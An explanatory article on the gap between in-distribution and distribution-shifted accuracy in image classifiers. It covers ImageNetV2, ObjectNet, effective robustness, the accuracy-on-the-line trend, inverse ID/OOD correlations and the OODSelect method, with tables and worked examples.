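# The accuracy gap between in-distribution and shifted images in image classifiers, and how far curated web-scale data closes it

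## What is the gap, and on which test images is it measured?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "teapot". Developers train it on labelled images, using a procedure that adjusts its internal parameters until its predictions mostly match the labels. They then test it on labelled images not used in training. For more than a decade, both kinds of image have usually come from ImageNet, a collection released in 2009. Its standard version has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images, which serve as the test set. The main score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the classifier's first prediction is the listed label. Top-5 accuracy, a more lenient score, is the share for which the listed label is among the first five predictions.

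By 2020 the best models reached nearly 90 percent top-1 accuracy on the ImageNet validation set. The same models were less accurate, sometimes far less, on pictures of the same kinds of object from other sources, and this difference is the accuracy gap.

The validation score is a fair estimate of accuracy on more images of the same kind, but it is too high for images in general, because the validation images came from the same process as the training images and share its biases. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell camels from cows when every camel stands on sand and every cow on grass. It can do very well on new images from the same source by relying on the ground alone, but it would then misclassify a cow on sand.

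Accuracy on test images drawn in the same way as the training set is in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Accuracy on images with the same labels that someone collected, rendered or altered differently is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The gap is a subtraction:

gap = ID accuracy − OOD accuracy, in percentage points, over the same classes.

The classes and their meanings must stay the same when the images shift, because otherwise the accuracy gap would also reflect a change of task. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) therefore restricted the ImageNet validation set to the classes it shares with each shifted test set before comparing scores. For natural shifts, they also used only test sets that people had reviewed for correct labels, so that an ideal classifier would show no substantial gap.

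Taori and colleagues divide shifts into natural and synthetic. A natural shift uses unmodified images, such as new photographs, unusual viewpoints or sketches. A synthetic shift alters existing images, for example with noise, blur, a change of artistic style or an adversarial perturbation (a tiny change computed to make the classifier fail). Natural shifts are closer to what happens when classifiers are used in practice, but they are hard to specify precisely, whereas synthetic shifts are easy to define exactly and apply to any image.

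### The standard test sets

The mildest natural shift is ImageNetV2. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built it in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure as closely as they could, and only the images were meant to differ.

*ObjectNet* deliberately randomises background, rotation and viewpoint. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid crowd workers to photograph objects in their own homes, telling them which object to use, how and where to pose it, and where to hold the camera. A chair may lie on its back, or a teapot may appear from above. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. It comes with no training set, its licence forbids training on the images, and each image has a one-pixel red border so that people can search for leaked copies. On the shared classes, six well-known networks from 2012 to 2018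 lost 40 to 45 points of accuracy, although those classes are only slightly harder than the average ImageNet class.

Two further sets leave photography behind. ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white drawings of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-R covers 200 of the classes with renditions, meaning paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other depictions. An ordinary ImageNet model has little experience of either, because the ImageNet instructions told annotators to avoid drawings and paintings. (The web is full of both, which matters for models trained on web data.)

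ImageNet-A is harder to interpret. Taori and colleagues describe how its creators downloaded a large number of labelled photographs from Flickr, DuckDuckGo, iNaturalist and other sites, and kept those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. ResNet-50 is a widely used convolutional network with about 76 percent accuracy on ImageNet. Its failure on ImageNet-A results from this selection and doesn't measure how often it fails on photographs in general. The selection also distorts the results for other models. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet perform near chance on ImageNet-A, but above that level, accuracy on ImageNet-A rises steeply with ImageNet accuracy.

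ImageNet-C is the standard synthetic test set. It contains the ImageNet validation images altered by noise, blur, simulated weather such as fog and snow, or digital damage such as JPEG compression, at graded levels of severity. The object, pose and background don't change, so any drop in accuracy comes from the corruption.

| Test set | What changes | Kind of shift | Classes | Loss of ordinary ImageNet models |
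|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | Nothing (the reference) | None | 1,000 | 0 by definition |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs from a repeated collection | Natural | 1,000 | 11 to 14 points |
| ObjectNet | Random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | Natural | 313 (113 shared with ImageNet) | 40 to 45 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings in place of photographs | Natural | 1,000 | – |
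| ImageNet-R | Renditions in place of photographs | Natural | 200 | – |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | Natural, filtered | 200 | Near-chance accuracy for models weaker than ResNet-50 |
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions | Synthetic | 1,000 | Depends on corruption and severity |

A dash stands for a missing figure, not for a loss of zero.

### The ImageNetV2 replication

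The smallest loss in the table is in some ways the most puzzling, because ImageNetV2 was meant to replicate the original test set. Recht and colleagues wanted to know whether ten years of tuning models against one test set had produced scores that held only for that set. They collected new images from Flickr using the documented search queries, and took only images uploaded in roughly the same period as the originals. They then showed the candidates to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each task showed a grid of 48 images with the definition of one class, and workers ticked every image that belonged to the class, even if the scene was cluttered or the object was partly hidden. At least ten workers saw each image. The grids also included images from the original validation set, so the same workers judged both old and new images.

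An image's selection frequency is the fraction of workers who ticked it. An image that everyone ticks is easy to recognise as a goldfish, and one with a low frequency is confusing or mislabelled. For each class, Recht and colleagues estimated the distribution of selection frequencies among the original images and drew ten new images to match it. If 40 percent of the original goldfish fell between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish came from that range. After a manual check for wrong labels, they had 10,000 images with an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the originals. By this measure, the new test set was, if anything, slightly easier.

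Every model did worse on it. The average drop was 11.8 points, and the figures for some representative models are these:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNetV2 accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Rank on ImageNet | Rank on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-5 Large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
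| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 11.8 | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (pre-neural method) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 65 | 65 |

For the best model, the drop in top-5 accuracy alone, from 96 to 90 percent, undid roughly five years of progress in the annual ImageNet competition. Yet the order of the models hardly moved. A straight line fits the results well:

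ImageNetV2 accuracy ≈ 1.11 × ImageNet accuracy − 20.2.

For ResNet-152 the line gives 66.7 percent, close to the 67.0 that Recht and colleagues measured.

They used this pattern to distinguish three possible causes. The first is chance, since any sample of images may happen to be hard. But with 10,000 images, the sampling error is at most about one point either way, too small to explain the gap. The second is adaptive overfitting, in which developers have tuned their models against the validation set so often that the scores no longer reflect ability. If that were the main cause, later and more heavily tuned models should gain less on new images than on old ones. Instead, the slope of 1.11 means that each point gained on ImageNet brings slightly more than a point on ImageNetV2. This evidence isn't conclusive, as Recht and colleagues concede, because tuning might have inflated every model's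 score by the same amount without changing the slope. That leaves the third cause, a difference between the two sets of images despite the care taken to avoid one.

A second experiment showed that the choice among correctly labelled images can change accuracy substantially. It used two more test sets drawn from the same pool of Flickr candidates, both with correct labels. One contained images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 (average 0.85), and the models scored only 3.2 points lower on it than on the original test set. The other contained the ten most frequently selected images in each class (average 0.93), and the models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original. Accuracy differed by about 14 points between the easiest and hardest of the three new sets, which is roughly the range that separates all the convolutional networks after AlexNet from one another.

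Recht and colleagues also sketch a simple model of why the ranking survives such shifts. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, and difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Suppose a classifier with skill s gets an image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Averaging over the images gives

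accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

A new test set changes μ and σ but not each classifier's skill s. After the transformation Φ⁻¹, the accuracies on the two sets are therefore linear functions of each other, and the more skilled classifier is more accurate on both. This account is explicitly offered as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It illustrates what the linear fit suggests, that the new images affect all these models like a common rise in difficulty. Researchers use the same regularity to define effective robustness, a model's OOD accuracy beyond what its ID accuracy predicts.

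### The statistical objection

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the new test set wasn't really matched to the old one. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is. Although these estimates are right on average for any given image, matching on them still leaves the sets mismatched.

Their analogy uses two piles of coins. Every coin in the first pile always lands heads, and the coins in the second are fair. To find coins in the second pile that match the first, someone flips each coin ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. A few fair coins will pass. Their first ten flips look the same as those of the rigged coins, but another ten would reveal the difference.

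The original ImageNet images had already been filtered once for clear examples. The raw Flickr candidates had not, so they probably included many more unclear images. When a Flickr image and an ImageNet image both score 0.75, the Flickr image is therefore more likely to have scored too high by chance, and the ImageNet image is more likely to have scored too low. Matching images by score tends to pair a worse Flickr image with a better ImageNet one.

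The size of the bias can be calculated exactly in a toy model. Suppose true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among Flickr candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution, which is shifted toward higher values, in ImageNet. If n workers judge each image, the matched set is a mixture in which a share n / (n + α + β) is distributed like ImageNet and the remaining (α + β) / (n + α + β) like the unfiltered Flickr candidates. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, about 29 percent of the matched set is distributed like the Flickr candidates. That share shrinks as workers are added but stays above zero for any finite number of workers.

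Engstrom and colleagues then tested the idea on the real images. They collected new judgements from 40 workers per image and found average selection frequencies of 85.2 percent for ImageNet and 80.7 percent for ImageNetV2. ImageNetV2 had appeared to be two points ahead in the earlier study, but was now 4.5 points behind. Both figures probably rose because the workers had passed a reliability screen that the earlier study didn't use. The screen should not have favoured either set, since workers couldn't tell which set an image came from. The bias also shows up in the original data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five judgements per image instead of ten, the drop in the models' accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected with noisier readings.

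Reweighting ImageNetV2 by the new 40-worker readings to match the two sets reduces the accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those readings are still noisy, so some bias remains. The jackknife, a standard statistical correction, brings the drop to 4.6 points, and a fuller model of the true selection frequencies brings it to 3.6 ± 1.5. By that last estimate, faulty matching accounts for about 8 of the 11.7 points. The slope of the line also falls, from 1.13 in their data to 1.01 ± 0.09, so it no longer suggests that better models lose less accuracy. This makes adaptive overfitting slightly more plausible, though a slope of one is still not a sign of diminishing returns.

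The remaining 3.6 points may shrink further, because the correction ignores that some workers tick more boxes than others regardless of the image. Standards may also have changed between the two collections, in which case the original images passed two slightly different filters and the new ones only one. Alternatively, the remainder may be a real shift of some other kind.

A ResNet-152 still scores 67 percent on ImageNetV2, but most of the drop can now be traced to images whose labels fewer people endorse. Engstrom and colleagues note that a difference in selection frequency is itself a distribution shift worth studying, and that models are sensitive to it.

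### People on the same images

If the new images were simply harder, people should lose accuracy on them too. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested this over a year in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They first corrected the scoring, because many ImageNet images have several right answers. A photograph labelled "desk", for example, may also show a screen and a coffee mug. Three of the researchers reviewed every distinct prediction that 72 models had made on about 40,000 images from ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and marked each one right or wrong. About a fifth of the images had more than one valid label. The resulting metric, multi-label accuracy, counts a prediction as correct if it matches any valid label.

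Five people labelled 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, shuffled together, choosing among all 1,000 classes. They had trained on other validation images, could look at 100 training examples per class, and had written a guide to telling similar classes apart.

All five human labelers scored within one point of their ImageNet accuracy on ImageNetV2. The best of them scored 97.3 percent on ImageNet and 96.5 percent on ImageNetV2. A ResNet-50 fell from 84.2 to 75.7 percent. The best model in the study, which had also trained on a billion Instagram images, fell from 95.5 to 89.6 percent. One labeler started at almost the same accuracy as that model but fell only from 95.7 to 94.8 percent, so high starting accuracy can't explain why the labelers' scores dropped less.

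On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best human labelers exceeded 99 percent accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while the best model dropped from 95 percent on ImageNet to 89 percent on ImageNetV2. Most of the human errors were on images of animals, especially dog breeds.

Five people is a small sample, and all five co-wrote the study. Three had seen the test images during the earlier annotation, but then avoided them for six months. The two who had never seen them showed the same pattern, and both beat the best model. With 1,000 images per set, each human score is uncertain by one or two points, so the results can rule out an eight-point drop in human accuracy but not a small one.

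This finding is compatible with crowd workers ticking ImageNetV2 images less often, because the crowd workers and the trained labelers did different tasks. A crowd worker glances at a grid of 48 pictures and decides whether each fits one given class. The labelers in the study by Shankar and colleagues knew the class list well, took a median of 26 seconds per image and got credit for any valid label. An image can be unclear enough to lose some ticks and still be recognisable to someone who looks carefully. On this reading, the ImageNetV2 images are somewhat less obvious, which barely affects trained people's accuracy but lowers the models' accuracy by several points.

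Later work on labels suggests that the gap is smaller. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that 23.85 percent of ImageNetV2 images have two valid labels and another 24.03 percent have more than two, far above the fifth that Shankar and colleagues counted across their images. The annotation methods differ, and the count depends heavily on how readily annotators accept a second label. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial portion of the ImageNetV2 drop to a higher share of multi-label images there than in the original set. That is plausible, but models in the study by Shankar and colleagues still lost 5 to 8 points under multi-label scoring. The corrections for labels and selection frequency probably remove some of the same points, because workers may also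 hesitate to select a cluttered picture with three right answers. Subtracting both effects in turn to reach zero would therefore probably count some points twice.

### Doubts about ObjectNet

Borji objected that Barbu and colleagues had tested object recognition models, which learn from pictures of mostly single objects, on ObjectNet's household scenes, which contain several. A network that answers "table" for a chair beside a table makes a rather different kind of error from one that can't recognise an upturned chair. ObjectNet has no multi-label annotations, so the answer "table" can't receive credit.

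To test how much this mattered, he drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 images of the 113 shared classes and gave the networks only the contents of the boxes. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than the published figures. When he ran his own code on both the full images and the boxes, the difference was 20 to 30 points, but his full-image scores were lower than those of Barbu and colleagues, possibly because he did not use test-time augmentation (averaging the answers over several altered copies of each image). The gain was largest for bananas, where accuracy rose from 26.9 percent on full images to 70.3 percent on the boxes.

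Borji calculates that adding 25 points to the best published result would still leave a gap to ImageNet accuracy. Cropping also makes the task easier by locating the object for the network, which isn't done on the ImageNet validation set.

His other doubt, that many of the images are hard even for people to recognise, is harder to settle. He found that the images people find easy tend to be the ones models find easy, but he calls this analysis qualitative and somewhat anecdotal, and it lacks controlled human scores like those for ImageNetV2. Clutter therefore accounts for some of the 40 to 45 points, and images that people would also get wrong account for an unknown further share. Taori and colleagues noted the label problems but kept ObjectNet among their test sets because a substantial drop remains after allowing for them.

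## How is robustness told apart from plain accuracy?

Researchers who propose a way to close the gap usually report accuracy on shifted images with and without their method. Taori and colleagues use two hypothetical models to show why this isn't enough. Model A scores 80 percent on the standard test set and 75 percent on the shifted one. Model B scores 90 and 76 percent. B leads by one point on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the two sets, while A's drops 5. B's lead may come entirely from being a better classifier in general.

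The gap alone is also a misleading measure of robustness. A program that guesses at random among 1,000 classes gets 0.1 percent right on both sets, so it has no gap. The gap also varies among ordinary networks. On ImageNetV2, PNASNet-5 loses less accuracy than the far weaker AlexNet. A fair comparison therefore requires knowing how much accuracy an ordinary model with the same in-distribution accuracy would keep on the shifted images.

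### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues plot each ordinary ImageNet model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical. On most shifts the points lie close to a straight line once both accuracies are on the logit scale:

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

The logit of an accuracy is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It is 0 at 50 percent, about 1 at 73 percent, about 2 at 88 percent and about 3 at 95 percent, so a rise from 88 to 95 percent is about the same size on this scale as a rise from 50 to 73. A line fitted on this scale never predicts an accuracy below 0 or above 100 percent.

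The line is the baseline trend. With slope b and intercept a, the OOD accuracy it predicts for a model with ID accuracy x is

β(x) = logit⁻¹( b · logit(x) + a ).

Each shift has its own a and b, and only standard models, trained on the usual ImageNet training set without any robustness method, enter the fit. Two definitions build on it:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

relative robustness = OOD accuracy with the method − OOD accuracy of the same model without it

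In an invented example, ordinary models with 60 percent ID accuracy reach 47 percent on a shifted set, and those with 76 percent reach 64 percent. In logits, these points are (0.405, −0.120) and (1.153, 0.575), and the line through them has slope 0.93 and intercept −0.50. Model A has 80 percent ID accuracy, a logit of 1.386, so the line predicts a shifted logit of 0.93 × 1.386 − 0.50 = 0.79, or 68.8 percent. Model A reaches 75 percent, so its effective robustness is 6.2 points. For model B the line predicts 82.5 percent, but it reaches 76 percent, 6.5 points below what an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy would achieve.

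The choice of scale matters most at high accuracy. A straight line through the same two points in raw percentages predicts 68.3 percent for model A, almost the same as before. But at 95 percent ID accuracy, it predicts 84.2 percent OOD accuracy, while the logit line predicts 90.4 percent. A model that scored 88 percent OOD at that ID accuracy would have positive effective robustness under the raw-percentage fit and negative effective robustness under the logit fit.

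Six points mean more on a mild shift than on a severe one, and the share of the gap closed takes this into account:

share of the gap closed = 1 − (the model's gap / the baseline gap at the same ID accuracy).

Model A has a gap of 5 points where the line predicts 11.2, so it closes 55 percent of the gap. This share is the model's effective robustness, 6.2 points, divided by the predicted gap. Closing 100 percent would mean having no gap at all, which is too strict a goal if people also find some of the shifted images harder.

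A useful method needs both effective and relative robustness to be positive. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) describe how replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses can make its effective robustness positive without making its relative robustness positive. Guessing reduces in-distribution and shifted accuracy in the same proportion, so the gap between them also shrinks. The table applies this trick to an ordinary model C on the invented line.

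| Model | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy on the line (%) | Effective robustness (points) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 | 68.8 | +6.2 | 55% |
| B | 90 | 76 | 82.5 | −6.5 | Below zero |
| C | 88 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 0 | 0% |
| C, with one answer in ten guessed | 79.2 | 71.6 | 67.9 | +3.7 | 33% |

All figures are invented or calculated from the invented line using its unrounded slope and intercept. The guessing version of C has a relative robustness of −7.9 points and would not be useful, even though it seems to close a third of the gap. Some adversarially trained models in the testbed of Taori and colleagues show a milder form of the same combination.

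Positive relative robustness alone is also easy to get. If an ordinary model with 80 percent ID accuracy replaces one with 76 percent, OOD accuracy rises from 64 to 68.8 percent. The gain is useful, but any equally accurate model would have produced it, so it isn't evidence that a robustness method works.

For a model trained on data other than ImageNet, effective robustness also depends on which test set is treated as in-distribution. This difficulty comes up again with web-trained models.

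### The testbed behind the line

Taori and colleagues ran 204 ready-made ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, for about a billion predictions in all. They list 78 standard models, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, 86 models with a robustness intervention such as adversarial training or special augmentation, and 30 models trained on much more data. (These counts add up to 194, ten short of the stated total.)

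Most of the conditions are synthetic: 38 kinds of corruption at up to five severities, a change of artistic style, and adversarial attacks. Of the seven natural conditions, four compare ImageNet with another collection: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, and single frames from two video datasets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Two more use the same videos to test consistency, counting a model as right only if it correctly classifies every frame in a set of up to 20 neighbouring frames that look alike to people. The seventh is ImageNet-A.

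The line fits best on ImageNetV2, where r², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, rounds to 1.00. It is 0.95 on both ObjectNet and the ImageNet-Vid-Robust frames, but 0.83 on the YTBB-Robust frames. Taori and colleagues attribute the looser fit mainly to YTBB categories that match ImageNet's classes poorly. The small size of the two video sets (2,530 and 1,109 frames) may also contribute. On ImageNet-A, the baseline consists of two lines that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy, where the trend bends sharply.

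Even on ImageNetV2, standard models don't sit exactly on the line. A wide ResNet-101 is 0.9 points below it and BN-Inception is 1.0 point above, although neither has any special robustness, so an effective robustness of half a point is well within the usual scatter. For comparison, the best result Taori and colleagues report for extra training data on this shift is a drop of 7.5 points instead of the predicted 8.6, which closes about 13 percent of the gap.

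### How general is the line?

Effective robustness is more meaningful the more closely ordinary models follow the baseline trend line. If ordinary models with the same ID accuracy differed widely on the shifted set, a model might land above the line by chance. Older theory gives little reason to expect a line, since it only limits the gap between the two accuracies, based on the distance between the two distributions. Miller and colleagues therefore trained more than 3,000 models and looked for the pattern well beyond ImageNet.

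They used the probit scale, Φ⁻¹(p), which has almost the same shape as the logit and also appears in the difficulty model of Recht and colleagues. Many of the models were trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes that has several independently made counterparts.

| Training data | Shifted test set | What changes | r² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | Repeated collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
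| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Images from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | Synthetic fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | Synthetic brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Repeated collection | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects | Re-rendered YCB-Objects | Lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | Time and place | 0.984 | 162 |
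| iWildCam (wildlife cameras), pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | Place | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | New camera locations | Place | 0.536 | 63 |

The YCB task is to estimate an object's pose, not its class. Miller and colleagues call all of these trends precise, but that is too strong for the last row, where the line leaves almost half of the variation unexplained.

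On CIFAR-10, even nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and kernel machines lie on the same line as modern neural networks. Miller and colleagues also varied model size, regularisation, the optimiser and the number of passes through the data, and trained on random subsets as small as 1 percent of the training set. Each change moved models along the line but not away from it.

On other shifts, the linear trend is weak or absent. In Camelyon17, models classify whether a patch of tissue contains tumour, and the shifted images come from a hospital absent from the training data, with different staining and imaging. Models with 95 percent ID accuracy score anywhere from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent on these images. Averaging over ten training runs doesn't remove this spread, and strong data augmentation only reduces it. One version of iWildCam that splits training and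 test images differently also has no regular trend.

Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 is another exception, with an r² of only 0.44. The same corruptions give straighter lines on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues don't know why.

### A simple model of the line

To see how a line could arise, Miller and colleagues study a problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The inputs are vectors with d components, normally distributed around μ for one class and −μ for the other, with standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift changes both quantities:

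μ′ = αμ + cΔ and σ′ = γσ.

The signal becomes stronger or weaker by the factor α and the spread changes by γ. The class centres also move by an amount c in a random direction Δ. A linear classifier with weights θ has ID accuracy

Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) )

and OOD accuracy

Φ( (α/γ) · θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) + (c/γσ) · θ·Δ / ‖θ‖ ).

The last term is the only one that could treat two equally accurate classifiers differently. In many dimensions, however, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. What remains is

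Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy),

a straight line on the probit scale. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, for example, a classifier with 90 percent ID accuracy has about 81.5 percent OOD accuracy, however its developer trained it.

The derivation also shows three ways the line can break. An adversary can choose Δ after seeing the classifiers. A classifier can learn from additional data that contain information about Δ, which can lift it above the line. The shift can also change the shape of the data's spread, not only its size. Ordinary Gaussian noise does this because it adds the same amount of variation in every direction, while images vary much more in some directions than in others.

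Miller and colleagues tested this third explanation. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, r² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This result supports the model, but the model concerns linear classifiers on artificial data and can't explain why fog on CIFAR-10 produces a linear trend while Gaussian noise doesn't.

### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy

A loose trend between ID and OOD accuracy makes effective robustness noisy. A downward trend would be worse, because the model with the best ID accuracy would then do badly under the shift. This could happen in Borji's example of cows on grass and camels on sand if the shifted images swapped the two backgrounds. A model that relied on the ground would gain ID accuracy and lose OOD accuracy. The ground would then be a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but misleads elsewhere.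 But a large study by Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported no such trade-off on any of its datasets.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found an inverse correlation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on Camelyon17. They took ten copies of a DenseNet-121 that differed only in the random seed of their original training, then retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds and for one to ten epochs (passes through the data), which gave 1,000 models. For almost every copy, retraining for more epochs slightly raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

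The differences in ID accuracy were small, so they also trained sets of 24 last layers together, using a penalty that pushed each layer to rely on different features. These models covered a much wider range of ID accuracy. In several copies, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy, then peaked and fell.

They also reproduced the earlier result that had missed this pattern. When they kept only the models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten copies together, differences between the copies hid the downward trend within each one, and the plot showed a vertical streak like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

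Teney and colleagues also tested five more datasets, using standard training methods and no diversity penalty, and found inverse patterns on four of them, to different degrees. One of the four was Waterbirds, where the background is a deliberately misleading cue. They also prove for linear regression that, when the spurious features change enough between the two distributions, adding another spurious feature lowers the ID error and raises the OOD error. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data together with irrelevant "nuisance" features can also be enough to make the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy negative.

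These results matter less for the ImageNet test sets than for medical images. Teney and colleagues arrange the patterns by the size of the shift and put ImageNetV2 at the mild end, where ID and OOD accuracy rise together. They call the arrangement informal and don't claim to know how common inverse trends are. But a linear trend among existing models only describes what existing training methods produce, and studies that keep only the models with the best ID accuracy will miss any that give up some of it for robustness.

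### OODSelect

A rising trend on a whole test set could also hide a falling trend on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, designed a method called OODSelect to look for such parts. It works in four steps:

1. Train a large and varied set of models, between 710 and 4,200 per dataset, on the same ID data.
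2. Record for every model and every OOD example whether the model classified it correctly.
3. Fix a subset size S and search for the S examples on which the correlation between the models' ID and OOD accuracy, both on the probit scale, is as low as possible.
4. Measure the correlation on that subset again with models that played no part in the search.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. In step 3, each example therefore gets a weight between 0 and 1, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to minimise

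correlation + λ · (S − sum of the weights)²,

where λ sets how strictly the total must match S. Of the models, 60 percent serve for the search, 20 percent for choosing settings and 20 percent for the final measurement.

For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset that Salaudeen and colleagues list with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line. The Spearman correlation uses only the models' ranks, so a few extreme models affect it less.

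| Dataset | Shift | Pearson, whole OOD set | Largest inverse subset | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | New hospital | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (text) | Demographic groups | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | New hospital | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS | Different photo collection | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
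| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | New hospital | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | New wildlife camera | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | Sketches | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Only the chest X-rays exceed half of the test set. They are also the most convincing case, because a subset of 50,000 X-rays still has correlations of −0.83 and −0.87 by the two measures. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers don't drive their results, but for PACS and hospital 5 the rank correlation is positive, so a few models may account for the negative figure there.

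A search for examples with a negative correlation will tend to find some, so the selection itself could have produced the effect. The main safeguard is testing on held-out models. If the correlation had come only from accidents in the models used for the search, it should have vanished with new ones, and mostly it didn't. On the chest X-rays, it was weaker but still present when the search and the final test used different families of architecture. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the whole set. Subsets of the most often misclassified examples mostly had correlations near zero when they were small, although the correlation reached −0.44 on the chest X-rays and −0.51 for hospital 5. Difficulty may thus explain some of the effect, but not its full strength.

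These checks show that the inverse pattern is a stable property of the chosen examples across models of this kind. They don't show how large a natural group the examples form, because the search can add images that don't follow the pattern. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a stronger model scores 70 percent on 60 of 100 images where a weaker one scores 50, and 60 percent on the other 40 where the weaker one scores 70. The stronger model leads by 66 to 58 percent on all 100 images, but trails by 62.7 to 64.5 percent on a subset made of the 40 images plus 15 of the 60. This "inverse" subset contains 55 of the 100 images, although the stronger model does worse on only 40. Correlation also gives the direction of a trend but not its steepness, so even a correlation of −0.96 can go with a small loss of accuracy.

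Salaudeen and colleagues describe no test on held-out *images*, which would show whether new pictures of the same kind behave the same way. Such a test would require knowing what the selected examples have in common, and there is little evidence on this. In Terra Incognita, the selection plausibly favours partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots over centred bobcats in daylight. Among the chest X-rays, the share of patients with a certain group of pleural conditions rises from 61 to 68 percent, a real but modest difference. Salaudeen and colleagues also had language and vision models propose descriptions for three image datasets, but one description for VLCS was "x-ray or radiographic", even though VLCS is a set of everyday photographs. They concede that this approach gave no consistent results.

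Wrong labels could also explain part of the pattern. In a two-class task, a better model is more likely to give the true answer on a mislabelled image, which is then counted as an error. The comparison with often-misclassified examples only partly rules this out, because weaker models may match the wrong label often enough to keep a mislabelled image out of the hardest group.

Teney and colleagues cite work from before OODSelect in which Gal Kaplun and colleagues found such a subset in CIFAR-10, where accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. None of the seven datasets in the table is a shifted version of ImageNet. The closest is PACS, which includes sketches, but its subset is the smallest and least certain. The tight trend on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet therefore remains a sound baseline for average accuracy, but a model with positive effective robustness there may still do worse than its predecessors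 on some kinds of images.

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which classify from class names without further training on the ID data. On the selected subsets, the correlation for these models was positive for every dataset, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. They do not count this as robustness, because the ID and selected examples are both out-of-distribution for a model that trained on neither, and both may be in-distribution if its training data included the public datasets.

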